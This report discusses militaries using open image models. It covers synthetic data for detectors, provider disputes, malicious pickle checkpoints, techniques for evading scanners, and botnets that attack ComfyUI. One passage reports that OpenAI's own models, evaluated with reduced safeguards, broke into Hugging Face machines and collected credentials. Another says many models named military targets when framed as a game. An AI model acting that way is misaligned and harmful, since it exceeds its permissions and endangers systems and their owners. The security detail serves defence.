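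A vision-language model wrote captions for the real photographs, and the team trained each adapter on its captioned pictures for 2,000 steps. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, then wrote new scene descriptions based on the captions. The adapted FLUX models used these descriptions to make 150 pictures of each vehicle type, 2,250 in all. Another program drew a box around the vehicle in each picture. The team didn't need to check the vehicle type by hand, because it knew which adapter had made each picture.

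The researchers trained the detector on different mixtures of pictures and tested it on 449 other real photographs. A detection counts as correct if it names the right type and its box overlaps the true box well enough. The measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and the cut-off for the figures below is 0.5. For each type $c$, the score is the average precision

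$$AP_c=\int_0^1 p_c(R)\,dR$$

where $R$ is the share of the real vehicles that the detector finds and $p_c(R)$ is the share of its detections that are correct at that level. The final score, called mAP₅₀, is the mean of $AP_c$ over the 15 types, written here as a percentage. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

| Pictures used to train the detector | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
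|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| FLUX only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real and FLUX | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and FLUX with ControlNet | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Real and 3D simulation | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, FLUX and 3D simulation | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Real, FLUX with ControlNet and 3D simulation | 82.7 | 89.3 |

Adding FLUX pictures to 8 real photographs of each vehicle type raised the score by 8 points, and adding them to 24 raised it by about 3. These are useful gains that required no new photographs. But increasing the number of real photographs from 8 to 24 per type, without synthetic pictures, raised the score by 20 points, so a force that can still take photographs should probably do that first.

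Conventional 3D simulation also helped more than FLUX. It added 15 points to the smaller set and 5 to the larger, and adding FLUX pictures then gained only another point or so. This is probably because FLUX tended to show vehicles from the front or slightly to one side, even when prompted for other views. The team corrected this with ControlNet, using outlines of 3D models to set each vehicle's pose. With 8 real photographs per type, this improved every mixture, but it required 3D models, which plain FLUX doesn't need.

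The test was fairly easy. Most of the photographs, which the team collected from the web, showed vehicles close up, and the researchers expect small and distant vehicles to be harder. They also used another 150 real photographs, 10 of each type of vehicle, to choose which version of the detector to keep. The experiment with 8 photographs of each type used only 120 real photographs for training, so an army with only 8 photographs of a vehicle could not exactly repeat the procedure.

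Meier had already warned that synthetic data can make a detector worse. In a study that Meier summarises, Hennicke and colleagues used pictures from Stable Diffusion to adapt existing networks to new tasks. The networks did worse than with comparable real pictures, even after the researchers modified the method. Geng and colleagues made a stricter comparison, training some classifiers on Stable Diffusion's pictures and others on real pictures selected from LAION-2B, the generator's own training data. The classifiers trained on real pictures consistently did better.

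These results conflict less with the Dutch ones than they seem to. Fokkinga and colleagues also found that detectors trained only on FLUX pictures did worse than those trained on real photographs, by 14 points in the smaller experiment and 25 in the larger. The gain came from combining the two, probably because the generated pictures showed familiar vehicles in dust, snow or woodland, which the few photographs did not. Meier's advice that machine-learning experts should supervise such work seems right, since the same generator can raise or lower a detector's score depending on the mix of real and generated pictures.

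### What a self-run model adds

Meier prefers open models mainly because providers filter prompts. It is unclear how often this would hinder an army. The Dutch team got its descriptions of tanks and howitzers in the field from GPT-4, which is a hosted model. Refusals vary across hosted AI. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the commercial models that Vals AI's researchers tested identified military targets at once, and almost all did when told it was for a game. Those tests did not cover image generators. A filter is more likely to block a picture of a wounded soldier for a first-aid course, because classifiers cannot easily distinguish it from other gore. A self-run model has a clear advantage in that case.

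Fine-tuning on restricted pictures is a stronger reason. Even an unfiltered model may be unable to draw a Boxer armoured vehicle until it is trained on photographs of one, and those photographs may be secret. An army that has downloaded the weights can train an adapter on its own machines and keep the pictures there, whereas a provider that offers training as a service normally needs the customer to upload them. The Dutch study shows that training on 8 pictures can help, but all of its photographs came from the public web, so it did not test the handling of secret ones.

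Prompts can be sensitive too. A request for 500 pictures of one type of bridge under snow suggests where a force may be planning to operate. Under its public affairs rules, the Department of Defense treats prompts like any other information, and staff may not enter non-public information into commercial AI outside the department's control. The rules do not exclude hosted services under a government contract. When the Pentagon adopted Google's Gemini, the company said that it would not train its public models on the department's data, according to Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform* (2025). That promise covers only training, so the customer needs separate terms on how long the provider keeps prompts and who can read them. The privacy of a self-run model also depends on how people use it. If the Dutch team had worked with secret photographs, sending their captions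 to GPT-4 would have disclosed part of what the photographs showed.

Armed forces cannot use an ordinary hosted service on a network cut off from the internet. Some companies, such as Black Forest Labs, license models to run on a customer's own computers, so a public open-weight model is not strictly necessary, but downloading one for free is much simpler for a small unit. The unit can copy a compressed model onto a laptop with a gaming graphics card and generate pictures where there is no connection, without waiting for a contract.

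### When a provider and an army disagree

Independence from a provider's terms was a fairly abstract advantage until 2026, when the US government fell out with Anthropic, the maker of the language model Claude. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The department wanted access for all "lawful purposes", according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

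On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The court called the administrative record behind these actions "slim" and ruled them unlawful in late August.

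A second case, about a designation under a different law, went the other way. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised and necessary. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority thought it was the Secretary's job to weigh the risks of a new technology. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case.

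The dispute did not involve an image model, and the government itself ordered the cut-off. Still, the majority accepted as reasonable the fear that a provider could change a model after the customer has come to rely on it, and this fear applies to any hosted model. A developer cannot change a checkpoint already on an army's own disk, though it can build in restrictions before release.

Armed forces can also reduce dependence by using several providers. On 31 August the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the chatbot Grok to its staff platform alongside Gemini, and an official told Vincent that the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". That works for a customer of the Pentagon's size. Switzerland has far less bargaining power with American companies, and it might also have to worry about what the US government orders them to do. Meier's preference for open models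 makes more sense for a small country.

### Licences and the ChatBIT precedent

Someone who downloads a model is not bound by the provider's terms of service but has to accept a licence. Apache 2.0, the licence of the first Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, contains no clause against military use. The non-commercial FLUX terms and the research licence of Qwen-Image-2.1 would probably not cover routine use by an army, whatever they allow in research. For such use, the army would have to negotiate with the developer and would again depend on a company's terms, at least legally.

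Some developers of open-weight models have prohibited military use, but such a ban is hard to enforce against a state. The developer would first have to discover the use, which is difficult because a model on a closed military network sends no data back, and then sue, quite possibly in that state's own courts. In the United States, a copyright owner can generally claim compensation when the federal government uses a work without permission, but cannot get a court order to stop it. A licence probably has more effect on contractors and research institutes, which have to consider their customers, their reputations and their lawyers' advice.

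The best-known precedent involves a language model, Meta's open-weight Llama. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had used it to build a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. Meta's terms prohibited military uses and the company said the researchers had no authorisation, but it could not take the weights back. The research paper on which Reuters based its account does not establish that any Chinese unit used ChatBIT in service.

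### What armed forces are known to use

The largest documented adoption is of hosted language models. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform intended for more than three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors, with Gemini as its first model. By July it had almost 1.7 million users, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). The Pentagon has cleared every tool on the platform for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

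The military version of ChatGPT is mostly for working with documents. Vincent describes it as offering chat, files, projects and custom assistants for planning, policy, logistics and administration, with more features to follow. The commercial versions of ChatGPT and Gemini also generate images, so some staff may get an image generator as part of a chatbot. They would then be using a filtered, hosted image model, the opposite of what Meier recommends for military users.

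There is much less evidence for image models in particular. *NCO Journal*, a US Army magazine, used AI to make the picture that accompanies a reprint of Losey's *Pentagon Taps Google Gemini, Launches New Site to Boost AI Use*, but the credit does not name the generator. The influence operations that Meier describes are better documented. Microsoft found that actors aligned with the Chinese Communist Party had spread generated pictures of burning roads and houses during the Hawaii wildfires of August 2023, to support a story about an American "weather weapon". The Stanford Internet Observatory found that fake accounts in apparently pro-Western campaigns used faces made by an older kind of generator that does not work from prompts. Neither case shows that an army ran an open text-to-image model.

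For open-weight image models, the firmest evidence is for their use in research. The Dutch detector study used FLUX and the Swiss deception experiment used Stable Diffusion, and neither put a system into service. Public records could easily miss operational use, because a soldier can install an open model on an ordinary gaming computer without signing a contract or opening an account, and no provider would have a record of it.

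## Malicious code in model files

A soldier who installs an open model on a gaming computer has to load a file that a stranger made, and with some file formats, loading the file is enough to run code the stranger put in it. The code then has the same access to documents, passwords and networks as the soldier's own programs. Most known cases involve pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk. PyTorch, the library that runs most open image models, has long used pickle for checkpoints.

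### How loading a model can run a program

In memory, a model is a structure of Python objects, with arrays of numbers inside layers and layers inside a network. Pickle saves this structure as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When someone loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python carries out the instructions in order and keeps the unfinished pieces on a stack, with the newest on top. At the last instruction, it returns whatever is on top, which should be the complete model.

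Most instructions only create a number or put an item in a list. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds that can do harm. Imports fetch a function or class by name from the Python software on the computer. Invocations call what an import has fetched, with arguments from the stack. Alterations change an existing object, which may be outside the model.

Harmless models also need instructions that call functions. A normal PyTorch checkpoint calls a PyTorch function that turns stored bytes back into an array. But the interpreter will also call the function that passes a command to the operating system if a file instructs it to. Kellas, Li and colleagues note in *PickleBall* (2025) that researchers have publicised this danger since 2011.

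An attacker can take a working checkpoint, add a few instructions and upload it under a plausible name. A user downloads it and copies it into the folder where the image program looks for models. The added instructions do nothing until the user picks the model from a menu. The loading library then unpacks the file and starts the pickle interpreter, which runs the added instructions and so calls an operating-system function with the attacker's command. The interpreter then finishes rebuilding the model, which makes pictures as usual, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

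Kellas and colleagues report that researchers have found malicious pickle files on Hugging Face that collect details about the victim's computer, steal login credentials or open a reverse shell. A reverse shell is a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker, who can then run commands on that computer. Because the victim's computer starts the connection, a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic won't stop it.

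### What safetensors changes

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file starts with a short number that gives the length of the header. The header is plain text and lists each array's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions. Everything after it is raw numbers. A matrix 3,072 numbers wide and 3,072 high, at two bytes per number, takes

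$$3072\times3072\times2=18{,}874{,}368\ \text{bytes},$$

so if it starts at position 0 of the data, the header gives its end as 18,874,368. The loader copies those bytes into memory and attaches the name. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker has nowhere to put one. It is also convenient, because a program can read the header and then load only the arrays it needs, as *CryptoTensors* (2025) explains.

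Kellas and colleagues consider the safetensors file format secure, and independent auditors have examined it. That judgement covers only the format. The weights stored in the file can still make the model misbehave, and the program that reads the file can have flaws. A model repository can also contain Python code alongside a safe safetensors file.

When developers convert a model to safetensors, they often leave the pickle version in the repository for people with older software, so users can still download it. Hugging Face runs a tool that converts models and sends the owner a request to accept the new file. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that owners had not accepted 83.5% of these requests.

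### How much pickle is still in use

Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found pickle in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 repositories that had similar download numbers and were created between July 2025 and June 2026. These figures suggest that most developers of popular new models now avoid pickle, but they can't be compared directly to measure a decline. The earlier count included old repositories and relied on file extensions, while the later one covered only new repositories and checked doubtful files.

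Both counts cover models of all kinds. The evidence for image models is thinner but points the same way. The first Stable Diffusion checkpoints were pickle files with the extension .ckpt. In October 2026 the image-model sharing site Arc en Ciel listed 16,064 downloadable files, of which 15,976 were safetensors and none were pickle (running count from Arc en Ciel's *Model Safety & Download Verification*). The site blocks pickle files, so the zero reflects its policy as much as its users' habits, and no outside party has audited the figure.

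Larger sites have published no comparable count. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 232,164 items on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, and found that 94% were adapters, but did not break them down by file format. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) collected safetensors metadata for 63,288 image adapters on one large platform, so the format is at least very common there. Nearly all newly shared image checkpoints and adapters are probably safetensors files by now, but this is inferred from one small site and some indirect signs.

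Older checkpoints are more likely to use pickle, as are other models used alongside an image generator. Many versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, still come as pickle files. An army that generates pictures to train a vehicle detector could therefore download a safe image model and then load a pickle file for the detector.

### How many uploads are malicious

Hugging Face hosted 2,669,500 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), so even a rare problem produces many cases. Scans of the site have produced very different totals, mainly because some count files that could run code and others count files found to be malicious.

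| Scan | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, early scan | Over 400,000 models | 3,354 able to run code |
| *Models Are Codes*, 2024 | Over 705,000 models | 91 malicious |
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 4.47 million model versions | 51,700 models with unsafe or suspicious issues |
| Qin and colleagues, 2026 | 706 pickle files checked by hand | None malicious |

The second row is the best guide to how many uploads are harmful. *Models Are Codes* (2024) introduced a detection system that found 91 malicious models, about one in 7,700, and 9 malicious scripts among more than 176,000 datasets. These counts are minimums because they include only what the system detected. The Chinese company Ant Group put the system to use.

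The security company Protect AI reported much higher numbers because it counted "unsafe/suspicious issues". It had recorded 352,000 of them by 1 April 2025, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. Such an issue is a reason to inspect a file but does not confirm that it is malware, because a model may have a good reason to run code when it loads.

To test such warnings, Qin and colleagues read the instructions in all 21 pickle files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". They found all 21 harmless, and most were ordinary YOLO detectors. They also found nothing malicious in 685 files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result. They did not check the other 8,838 files by hand, and their sample contained only popular repositories, so it would have missed malicious uploads with few downloads.

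Some files that researchers class as malicious are only demonstrations. Of the 92 malicious files Qin and colleagues used for testing, at least 24 did things like print a message to prove that the method worked. Others were real attacks. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described a group of malicious models on Hugging Face that it called nullifAI, according to 8kSec, a security training company. The models' makers had compressed the pickle instructions in an unusual way to hide them from scanners. Kellas and colleagues cite a study in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year.

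None of these scans counted image models separately, so the rate for image models could be higher or lower than one in 7,700. If most image models now use safetensors, their rate for this kind of attack is probably lower.

An attacker who broke into the hub could do more damage than any single uploader by altering models that people already trust. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, then collected credentials and reached several internal clusters. OpenAI later said the intruder was its own models, which it had been evaluating with reduced safeguards. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reports that Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to public models.

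### How scanners work and why they miss files

A scanner reads the pickle instructions without running them and checks which functions they import. ModelScan, from Protect AI, mainly uses a denylist of functions known to be dangerous. Fickling, from Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist and flags everything not on it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two.

PyTorch can load pickle instructions from several kinds of archive. An attacker can evade a scanner that handles fewer kinds by hiding malicious instructions in an archive it can't read. Qin and colleagues tried seven such files on ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling, and none of the three could scan any of them.

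An attacker can also use a function that is not on the denylist. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a test file that did this and could replace the model the user wanted with another one from the internet. The company uploaded the file to Hugging Face in September 2025, and the site's scanners did not detect it. Kellas and colleagues got two test models past two leading scanners, one with functions missing from the lists and one that reached a forbidden function indirectly.

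A subtler method exploits pickle's ability to refer to a function by a code number, which Python looks up in a table. A malicious file can change the table before using the number, so the dangerous function's name never appears next to the instruction that fetches it. Qin and colleagues built two test files this way. ModelScan read both and reported nothing wrong. PickleScan flagged them, but only because they imported something unfamiliar.

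Scanners also have ordinary bugs. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) disclosed three flaws in PickleScan that let a malicious PyTorch model pass unnoticed. JFrog rated them 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

Adding functions to a denylist catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms. YOLO detectors use getattr, a Python function that looks up a part of an object by name, to rebuild themselves. Attackers can use the same function, so finding it in a file is only weak evidence of an attack. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, tries to identify what each function is for. It follows the same loading path as the real library, simulates the risky instructions without running them, and sends the relevant ones to a language model to assess whether they look like normal rebuilding. The researchers compared DITTO with the other scanners on 959 harmless and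 92 malicious files.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns cover only files that a scanner could scan. PickleScan's 0% therefore leaves out the seven files with hidden instructions, all of which were malicious. DITTO's result depends on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano instead of the usual DeepSeek model, it missed 24 malicious files, all demonstrations. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes.

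Even a very good scanner produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If a share $\pi$ of files is malicious, and a scanner catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the chance that a flagged file is malicious is

$$P=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

If one file in 7,700 is malicious, the rates in the table give a $P$ of about 1.8% for DITTO and 0.05% for PickleScan. DITTO would flag about 54 harmless files for every malicious one, and PickleScan about 2,200. The true share among pickle files is probably higher than one in 7,700, because that figure counts models in every format, but the problem remains. People who see that many false alarms will learn to ignore them. JFrog, which sells a competing method, says its method removes 96% of the false alarms on Hugging Face.

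A second evaluation, *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026), tested scanners on files built at eBay and sorted into groups of variants, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. ModelScan was right every time it gave a verdict, but it gave one for only 49.6% of the groups and failed to finish on 48 of the malicious ones. Another scanner, ModelAudit, caught all 70 malicious groups but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. The harmless files it flagged contained custom rebuilding code of a kind that a cautious scanner would flag, but that false-alarm rate is probably too high for everyday use. ModelScan's result is more worrying, because a user could easily mistake an unfinished scan for a clean one.

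### Flaws in the libraries that load models

A library can also refuse to carry out dangerous instructions while it loads a file. PyTorch's "weights only" mode, the default since version 2.6, permits only a short list of functions. It blocks the simple attack described earlier, but also some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues found that 219 (15.4%) of 1,426 popular repositories holding only pickle files had at least one model that the mode would refuse. The makers of some libraries turn it off. The researchers' tool, PickleBall, analyses a library's source code to work out which functions its models need. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones.

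The restricted mode has also had a serious flaw. In January 2026 OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), an official advisory, warned that a specially made checkpoint could corrupt the computer's memory even in this mode, and perhaps run code. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0. The US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks that used it as of 30 January, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026). However, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases, bookworm and trixie, as vulnerable. An organisation that installs only its operating system's own packages, often a sensible rule, could be running a vulnerable version.

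Diffusers is more directly relevant here because it is made for image models. In December 2025, Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face Diffusers CogView4 Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* described a flaw in how Diffusers reads checkpoints for the image model CogView4. An attacker could use the flaw to run code on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious file. Red Hat, which makes a version of Linux for businesses, rated the flaw moderate because the attacker has to trick somebody into opening the file. That requirement gives less protection to users of image models, who routinely open files from strangers.

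A set of flaws in Diffusers came to light in 2026. Some models need their own Python code to run, and a repository can include it. Diffusers is supposed to refuse such code unless the user sets an option called trust_remote_code. But it made this check while downloading the model and loaded the code in a later step, so anything that changed or bypassed the download step could let code run without the user's permission. Storing the weights in safetensors did not prevent the attack, because the attack did not involve the weights.

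Zaban and Shani, at the security company Zafran, found two ways to do this. In one, the loading step looked for a Python file under a name that the check ignored. An attacker only had to add a file with that name, and the model would still work normally. The other depended on timing. Diffusers, which has about seven million downloads a month, fetched the model's settings first and the remaining files in a second request. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could insert new code. The gap was about 0.3 seconds in the researchers' tests, too short to target a particular victim. With a popular model, though, an attacker could repeatedly make and undo the change until it fell between some user's two requests. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), CISA recorded a working demonstration of the timing flaw but no attacks.

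OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) describes three related flaws that another researcher reported. In one, when a user loaded a model from a folder on their own disk, Diffusers ran any custom component code that the folder's settings called for, without making the check. Someone on a closed military network would normally load a model this way, after copying the folder from a computer with internet access. The closed network would keep the code from contacting an attacker outside, but not from damaging or altering files inside the network. Version 0.38.0, released around the end of April 2026, moved the check to the point where the library loads any outside code. For people who cannot update at once, OSV recommends searching the model's folder for unexpected Python files before loading it.

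## Attacks through interfaces and extensions

Checking a model's folder for unexpected Python files makes sense because most models don't need them, but extensions do. ComfyUI runs the Python code in its extensions when it starts, and users install extensions from strangers much as they download models. A malicious extension doesn't need a pickle file, so accepting only safetensors models doesn't stop this kind of attack.

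### How ComfyUI runs other people's code

ComfyUI consists of a Python server, which loads the models and does the calculations, and a page in the user's web browser, which shows the workflow as connected boxes. When the user asks for a picture, the page sends the workflow to the server as structured text, and the server runs each box in turn.

Users add an extension, or custom node, to ComfyUI by copying it into a folder called custom_nodes, either by hand or with ComfyUI-Manager, an extension that installs other extensions. *Don't Get Too Comfortable*, a 2024 study of ComfyUI by the security company Snyk, reports that the server executes the Python code of every extension in this folder each time it starts. The code therefore runs before anyone has used the node. If an attacker manages to write a single Python file into the folder, the server will execute it at the next restart.

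Workflows, which people export as text files and share in public galleries, can also be dangerous. A workflow file contains no program of its own, but it sets the inputs of each box, and some custom nodes run an input as Python code. In ComfyUI-Bmad-Nodes, an extension that Snyk examined, one box accepted a formula for a range of colours and passed it to eval, a Python function that runs text as code. The extension first removed risky words such as "import" from the formula, but the researchers wrote a formula that got past this check and ran a command on the computer. If a user who already had the extension loaded and ran a stranger's workflow, it could have executed the stranger's command even without finishing.

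ComfyUI has no built-in login. This matters little on a home computer, because by default the server accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. But many people use a laptop to reach a graphics card in another room or one they rent in the cloud. If they start ComfyUI with the option "--listen" and give no address, it accepts connections from any computer that can reach it. The usual advice is to put a reverse proxy in front of ComfyUI, a separate program that checks passwords before passing requests on.

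ComfyUI apparently still had both features in November 2026. A flaw published that month, described below, works because ComfyUI executes the code in its extensions folder when it restarts. The evidence about the login is less direct. In August the US agency CISA described flaws that let people send workflows to the server without logging in, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2422*, an advisory about ComfyUI-Manager, still recommends a reverse proxy with a password for anyone who can't update. This advice suggests that ComfyUI has no login of its own.

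### NullBulge and the Disney breach

In the best-documented attack through an image-generation tool, Ryan Mitchell Kramer of Santa Clarita, California, posted a supposed AI art program on GitHub and other sites in early 2024. The program contained a malicious file that gave him access to the computers of people who downloaded it, according to *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer*, the U.S. Attorney's Office's summary of his plea agreement.

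That spring a Disney employee downloaded the file onto a personal computer, giving Kramer access to the computer. He used this access to get into an online account where the employee stored personal and work passwords. He could then log in to Disney's Slack messaging service as the employee, without having to find a vulnerability in Disney's own systems. In May he downloaded about 1.1 terabytes of confidential data from thousands of Slack channels.

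In July Kramer wrote to the employee by email and on the chat service Discord, threatening to publish the Disney data and the employee's personal information. The employee did not answer. On 12 July Kramer released the Slack files together with the employee's bank, medical and personal records. He admitted that at least two other people had downloaded the malicious file and that he had got into their computers and accounts too.

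Kramer pleaded guilty to two felonies, breaking into a computer to get information and threatening to damage one, which each carried up to five years in prison. MyNewsLA reported that a federal judge sentenced him to one year and three months. Hoodline's *Santa Clarita Man Sentenced For Disney Slack Hack* (2026) dates the sentence to 15 May 2026.

Meier's March 2025 report called NullBulge a criminal group. NullBulge had presented itself as a group, and in June 2024 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub* described a group of hackers who said they opposed AI-generated art because it harmed the creative industry. Two months after Meier's report, prosecutors announced the plea agreement, which describes Kramer as one man pretending to belong to a fake Russia-based group. The plea agreement is the better account to follow because Kramer agreed to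 it.

The origin of the malicious program is harder to establish. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't name the program, but 404 Media identified it as ComfyUI_LLMVISION, an extension that connected ComfyUI to the language models GPT-4 and Claude 3. An archived copy of the extension's GitHub page from 9 June 2024 reads "COMPROMISED BY NULLBULGE GROUP" and mocks the owner for releasing AI tools on "such a weakly secured account". Taken literally, this means NullBulge hijacked an honest developer's account. But Teiss' *California man pleads guilty in AI tool scam* says Kramer developed the software himself as a fake version of ComfyUI.

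The prosecutors say only that Kramer posted the program, which he could have done from his own account or a stolen one. The message on the page is poor evidence of a hijacking, because it came from someone who was lying about who he was. He may have written the extension and later staged the break-in. The difference matters for preventing similar attacks, because checking an extension's author might expose an account created for the attack but would give false reassurance if the attacker had taken over a trusted one.

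### Pickai and the Chinese warning

An attacker can install a malicious program directly on a ComfyUI server that is open to the internet, whereas Kramer had to wait for people to install his.

On 17 March 2025 XLab, a research group at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, noticed a computer using flaws in ComfyUI to spread programs disguised as settings files. All were versions of one backdoor, which XLab named Pickai, after "pickpocket". (Here a backdoor is a program that lets an attacker back into a computer, not hidden behaviour in a model.) Pickai contacts its controller for instructions every two minutes and can run a command or open a reverse shell. With administrator rights, it copies itself to five places and adds random data to each copy so that no two have the same digital fingerprint. The server stays infected if any copy remains.

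XLab could count victims because the attacker had failed to register the last address in the program's list of controllers. XLab registered it, and at least 695 infected servers connected, mostly in Germany, the United States and China. Servers normally tried the last address only after those above it had failed, so the true number was probably higher. The count doesn't show how each server became infected, though ComfyUI flaws were the route XLab saw.

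The attacker's aim is also unclear. XLab named the backdoor Pickai because it thought the malware could steal sensitive AI data, but the commands it recorded on 6 June contained only two instructions, both to open reverse shells. XLab couldn't see what happened next. The attacker had also stored copies of Pickai on the website of Rubick.ai, a company that supplies software to online retailers. XLab says it told the company on 3 May and got no reply.

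On 27 May, China's National Cybersecurity Notification Center warned that hackers were already exploiting several serious flaws in ComfyUI. According to the Chinese text quoted by XLab, foreign hacker groups were attacking Chinese networks and looking for a chance to steal sensitive data. The quoted passage does not name the groups or their victims, so it is a sign of official concern more than independent evidence of espionage.

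### The mining campaign of March 2026

A year later, the internet-scanning company Censys found an attacker's tools and logs in an unprotected folder on a server. Its report *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes an operation that mined cryptocurrency on other people's graphics cards and appeared to turn their servers into relays for internet traffic. The tools show that an attacker needs little once a server is open.

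The attacker's scanner searches addresses belonging to large cloud companies. When it finds ComfyUI, it requests a list of the installed nodes (the building blocks of a workflow), which the server gives to anyone who asks. If a node accepts Python code as an input, the scanner sends a workflow with the attacker's code in that input, and the server runs it. The workflow also produces a small blank image so that it finishes without an error that might alert the owner. The scanner then clears the server's workflow history.

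If the server has no suitable box, the scanner looks for ComfyUI-Manager and uses it to install an extension that has one. In the newest version, the attacker had prepared a fake package on GitHub with no working boxes. Its installation script downloads the malware, so the attack is complete by the time the installation finishes. The Manager has security settings meant to prevent such installations. According to Snyk, the default in 2024 allowed only extensions from an approved list, and the developers later made it stricter. The servers compromised this way probably had old versions or looser settings.

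Censys recovered the results of one round of scanning, covering about 6,400 addresses.

| Result in the attacker's log | Servers |
|---|---|
| Running ComfyUI | 624 |
| With ComfyUI-Manager | 359 |
| Marked as vulnerable | 214 |
| With a box that already ran code | 80 |
| Successful attacks | 97 |

By this count, the attacker took over about one in six of the ComfyUI servers in the round, mostly through the fake package. The count comes from the attacker's own log, which may overstate the tool's success. Some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attacks. When Censys checked the supposedly vulnerable servers, many were open, but some required a login. Their owners may have added the login after the attack, or the scanner may have been wrong.

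Censys separately counted more than 1,000 ComfyUI servers, excluding honeypots, that attackers could reach over the internet. heise's *ComfyUI servers* reports the figure correctly, but some news outlets wrote that attackers had taken over all of these servers, which Censys did not say.

Removing the mining program and rebooting would have done little to clean an infected server. The malware hid its files from ordinary system tools and restored them if somebody deleted them. The scanner also left a custom node called "GPU Performance Monitor" that did report the name of the graphics card, but also downloaded the malware again every six hours. It added the attack to ComfyUI's default workflow as well, so a restart could bring the infection back.

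By 8 April Censys had found a new version with more ways to reach neighbouring machines. The old version already used any SSH keys it found, files that let one computer log in to another without a password. The new one also searched the local network for Docker and Redis, two common kinds of server software, set up without a password. A ComfyUI server that nobody considers important can therefore give an attacker access to more important machines.

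### NadMesh and the search for credentials

In July 2026, XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* (2026) described a more ambitious botnet, a network of infected computers under one controller. According to the report, its operator uses Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to collect the addresses of ComfyUI and several other AI programs. The botnet scans these ahead of random addresses, then tries more than 20 kinds of attack.

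Most of the attacks XLab lists target other software, such as Docker, Redis and the cluster manager Kubernetes, and none is specific to ComfyUI. The operator seems to treat an open ComfyUI server partly as a sign that its owner has been careless elsewhere on the same machine, so closing ComfyUI alone might not be enough to protect it.

NadMesh steals data that is worth more than time on a graphics card. It collects keys for Amazon's cloud service, access tokens for Kubernetes clusters and passwords stored in programs' settings. It also records the internal network's address ranges and uses the infected machine to scan the local network. The operator's control panel showed a count of 3,811 different Amazon keys, according to The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026). Nobody outside the operation has confirmed that number, and a criminal who wants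 to sell access has a reason to inflate it. XLab thought the botnet was still at an early stage.

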